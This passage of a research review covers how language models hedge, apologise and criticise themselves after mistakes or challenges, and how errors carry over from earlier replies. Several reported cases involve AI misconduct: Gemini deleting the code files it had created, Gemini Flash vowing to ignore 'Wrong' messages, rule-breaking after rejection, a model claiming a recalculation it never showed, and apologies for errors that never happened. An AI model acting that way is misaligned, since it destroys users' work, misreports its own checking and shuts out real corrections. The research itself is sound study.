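Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a key detail missing, so that one about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. They hedged on 16.4% of right answers, up from 8.2%, and on 27.3% of wrong answers, up from 22.3%, though the second increase could be due to chance. Hedging was therefore no better at distinguishing wrong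 answers from right ones. Some of the extra hedging was reasonable, since a right answer to a question with a missing detail may be a lucky guess.

None of these models had seen an earlier mistake. No one appears to have measured how often models hedge on right and wrong answers after seeing their own errors. In the closest result, Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B lowered its stated confidence as follow-up messages accumulated.

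An experiment on hedging would also have to account for changes in how readily the model hedges. If we treat a hedge as a yes-or-no report of doubt, the rates that Sadi and colleagues found give a $d'$ of about 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.57. A model that became readier to hedge might hedge on 50% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. Its $d'$ would be about the same, but its AUROC would rise to 0.60, because the AUROC of a yes-or-no signal depends partly on how often the signal appears.

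*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people also hedge to be polite and to protect their credibility, even without doubt. Both motives are stronger after criticism, so a model that has learned from human writing may then hedge more whether or not its next answer is doubtful. Automatic counts of hedges are also unreliable. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), only 18.3% of the replies that an automatic search flagged as hedges were actually hedges.

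### Apologies without corrections

Models often apologize when challenged without having found a mistake or changed their answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 210 questions and then challenged their answers, in terms ranging from mild doubt to "That's completely false". Of the 32,340 replies, 33% contained an explicit apology. The models kept their original claim in 58.7% of the replies with an apology and 68.1% of those without one, so an apology was only a weak sign of a changed answer.

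The models apologised more often as the challenges became harsher, from 22.5% of the time after mild challenges to 42.4% after strong ones. Yet about 96% of their first answers to factual questions were right, so they seldom had a factual error to apologise for. In one reply, a model told the user "You are right!", correctly repeated that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and apologised for a supposed error. A user could easily take the apology as a sign that the date had been wrong.

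Whether an apology comes with a change to the claim also depends on the model. Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 kept their claim in more than 85% of the replies in which they apologised, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B weakened or withdrew theirs in more than half. A language model labelled all the replies. It agreed with a human annotator on 97% of apologies but on only 71% of judgements about what happened to the claim, so the figures for changed claims are less certain.

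In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, 56.6% of genuine apologies in ordinary use accompanied a refusal or a non-answer. Many were probably phrases like "Sorry, I can't help with that" and had nothing to do with a mistake.

An apology doesn't reliably predict later behaviour either. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examined games in which AI agents could cooperate or defect and could send each other apologies. After apologising, agents sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected again, with large differences between models.

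### Self-criticism after repeated failure

In 2025 users posted conversations in which Google's Gemini criticised itself at length after failing at coding tasks. PC Gamer described one in which Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a bug and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) described a screenshot from June in which Gemini called itself a fool and wrote that it could no longer be trusted. Gemini then deleted the code files it had created. On 7 August Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. These individual cases don't show how often the behaviour occurred.

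In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave each of nine models a task and rejected every answer. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the replies from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration, despair and self-deprecation. In the longest version, the model received an unsolvable number puzzle and seven neutral rejections. Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and more than 70% of its conversations reached at least 5. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the share was below 1%.

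The self-criticism was a poor guide to the models' reliability. The puzzles had no solution, so an accurate reply would have said so instead of blaming the model's own ability. In other conversations, answers were rejected even for questions as simple as the capital of France.

The tone of a model's replies after mistakes seems to depend heavily on how developers train it after it has learned to predict text. Before this later training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models produced similar amounts of frustrated language. The later training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma to prefer calm replies, using 280 pairs of calm and frustrated ones. The share of replies scoring 5 or more for frustration fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. A model's tone after failure can therefore change without making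 it worse at solving problems. The tests didn't measure whether Gemma became better or worse at judging its own answers.

Models also tend to continue self-critical text once it is in their context. When Soligo and colleagues made the retrained model continue from highly self-critical passages, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. They caution that their results don't show whether such replies reflect internal states, role-play or patterns in the training text.

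Rejecting a model's answers can change its behaviour as well as its tone. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), rejection increased both frustrated language and rule-breaking, although the model was no worse afterwards at correcting arithmetic errors. In one reply that Soligo and colleagues quote, Gemini Flash wrote that it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect". A model that consistently ignored such messages would also ignore users who had found a real mistake.

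### Length, checking and earlier wording

Some models show more checking after an objection, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Huang and Zhang's arithmetic task. But a claim to have checked may only be a change in style. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, announced a recalculation but never showed it.

No study seems to have measured whether answers get longer after a mistake. The closest evidence concerns a model's earlier replies in general, not just mistaken ones. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models write replies in 350 real conversations, with either the full history or a reduced one. GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

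| What remained of the history | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Similar or better for three of the four models |
| Only the last exchange | Similar or better for three |
| Only the user's messages | Similar or better for one |
| Nothing | Worse for all four |

Replacing a model's earlier replies with summaries also made its new replies about 25% shorter. In one conversation about training neural networks, the reply written with the full history was 11,153 characters long and mostly answered the user's previous question. The reply written with summaries was 3,754 characters long and answered the current question. So if a model writes more after being shown its mistakes, the cause could be the long replies in its context rather than greater care.

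The earlier replies in this comparison came from the original chats, so the models were often responding after another model's replies. Huang and colleagues also ran a version with each model's own replies. Removing those replies did not reduce quality for two of the models, but it did for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2.

The researchers then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for harmful carry-over, and it flagged 104 (14%). Only six of these involved habits of reasoning or style. Most continued an earlier task that the user had moved on from, or repeated faulty code or false facts.

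Qwen3-4B showed the clearest stylistic habit. Its reasoning about a recipe program contained about 30 items beginning with "Also", and two turns later the list had grown to more than 50. When a user in another conversation asked it to reflect on its explanation of a programming technique, it wrote a second tutorial in the same format.

Errors carried over in a similar way. Qwen3-4B invented a 10-inch diameter for a tree in a word problem and used it in every later step, reaching $97.80 instead of $96. Without its earlier replies, it got the right answer. GPT-5.2 wrote code that looked for a software library in places that didn't exist, and the user supplied the proper syntax. The model replied "You're right" and updated the function names, but kept the wrong locations.

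To test whether length alone caused the carry-over, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The problem disappeared in all 96 flagged cases from the three most common categories. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because unrelated text contains no relevant error to repeat, and some replies might have been fine on a second attempt anyway. The test also left out the six style cases. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", which the researchers had inserted.

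### When admitting doubt helps the user

Changes in style can still be useful if they give people something to act on. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recorded moves from a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system places it. The four conditions below differed only in the system's message, and participants couldn't see the board in any of them.

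| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

The description helped without hedging because participants could compare the piece with the one the person had asked for. A written-out calculation can help a user in the same way. Hedges helped further when the researchers, who knew the right answers, added them to about half of the wrong moves.

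Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty made the system sound about as unsure as well-aimed hedges did, but they were much less useful. They turned people away from more right moves than wrong ones. Only 36% of the recorded moves were right, so about 44% of accepted moves would be right with the description alone, 53% with well-aimed hedges and 40% with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues asked people to judge recordings, so the effects might differ in a live conversation where the user can ask questions.

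The evidence on how users respond to apologies is mixed. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), apologies were the strongest positive predictor that students would stay engaged. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, hostile messages followed 3.16% of apologies and 1.66% of other replies. Both results are correlations, and users who are already annoyed may provoke more apologies. Neither shows whether an apology helped people trust the right answers. Some of the apologies to students could have helped with this because, unlike "I apologize for any confusion", they included a correction that students could check. One stated that the mean of a set of scores was about 12.167, not 11.
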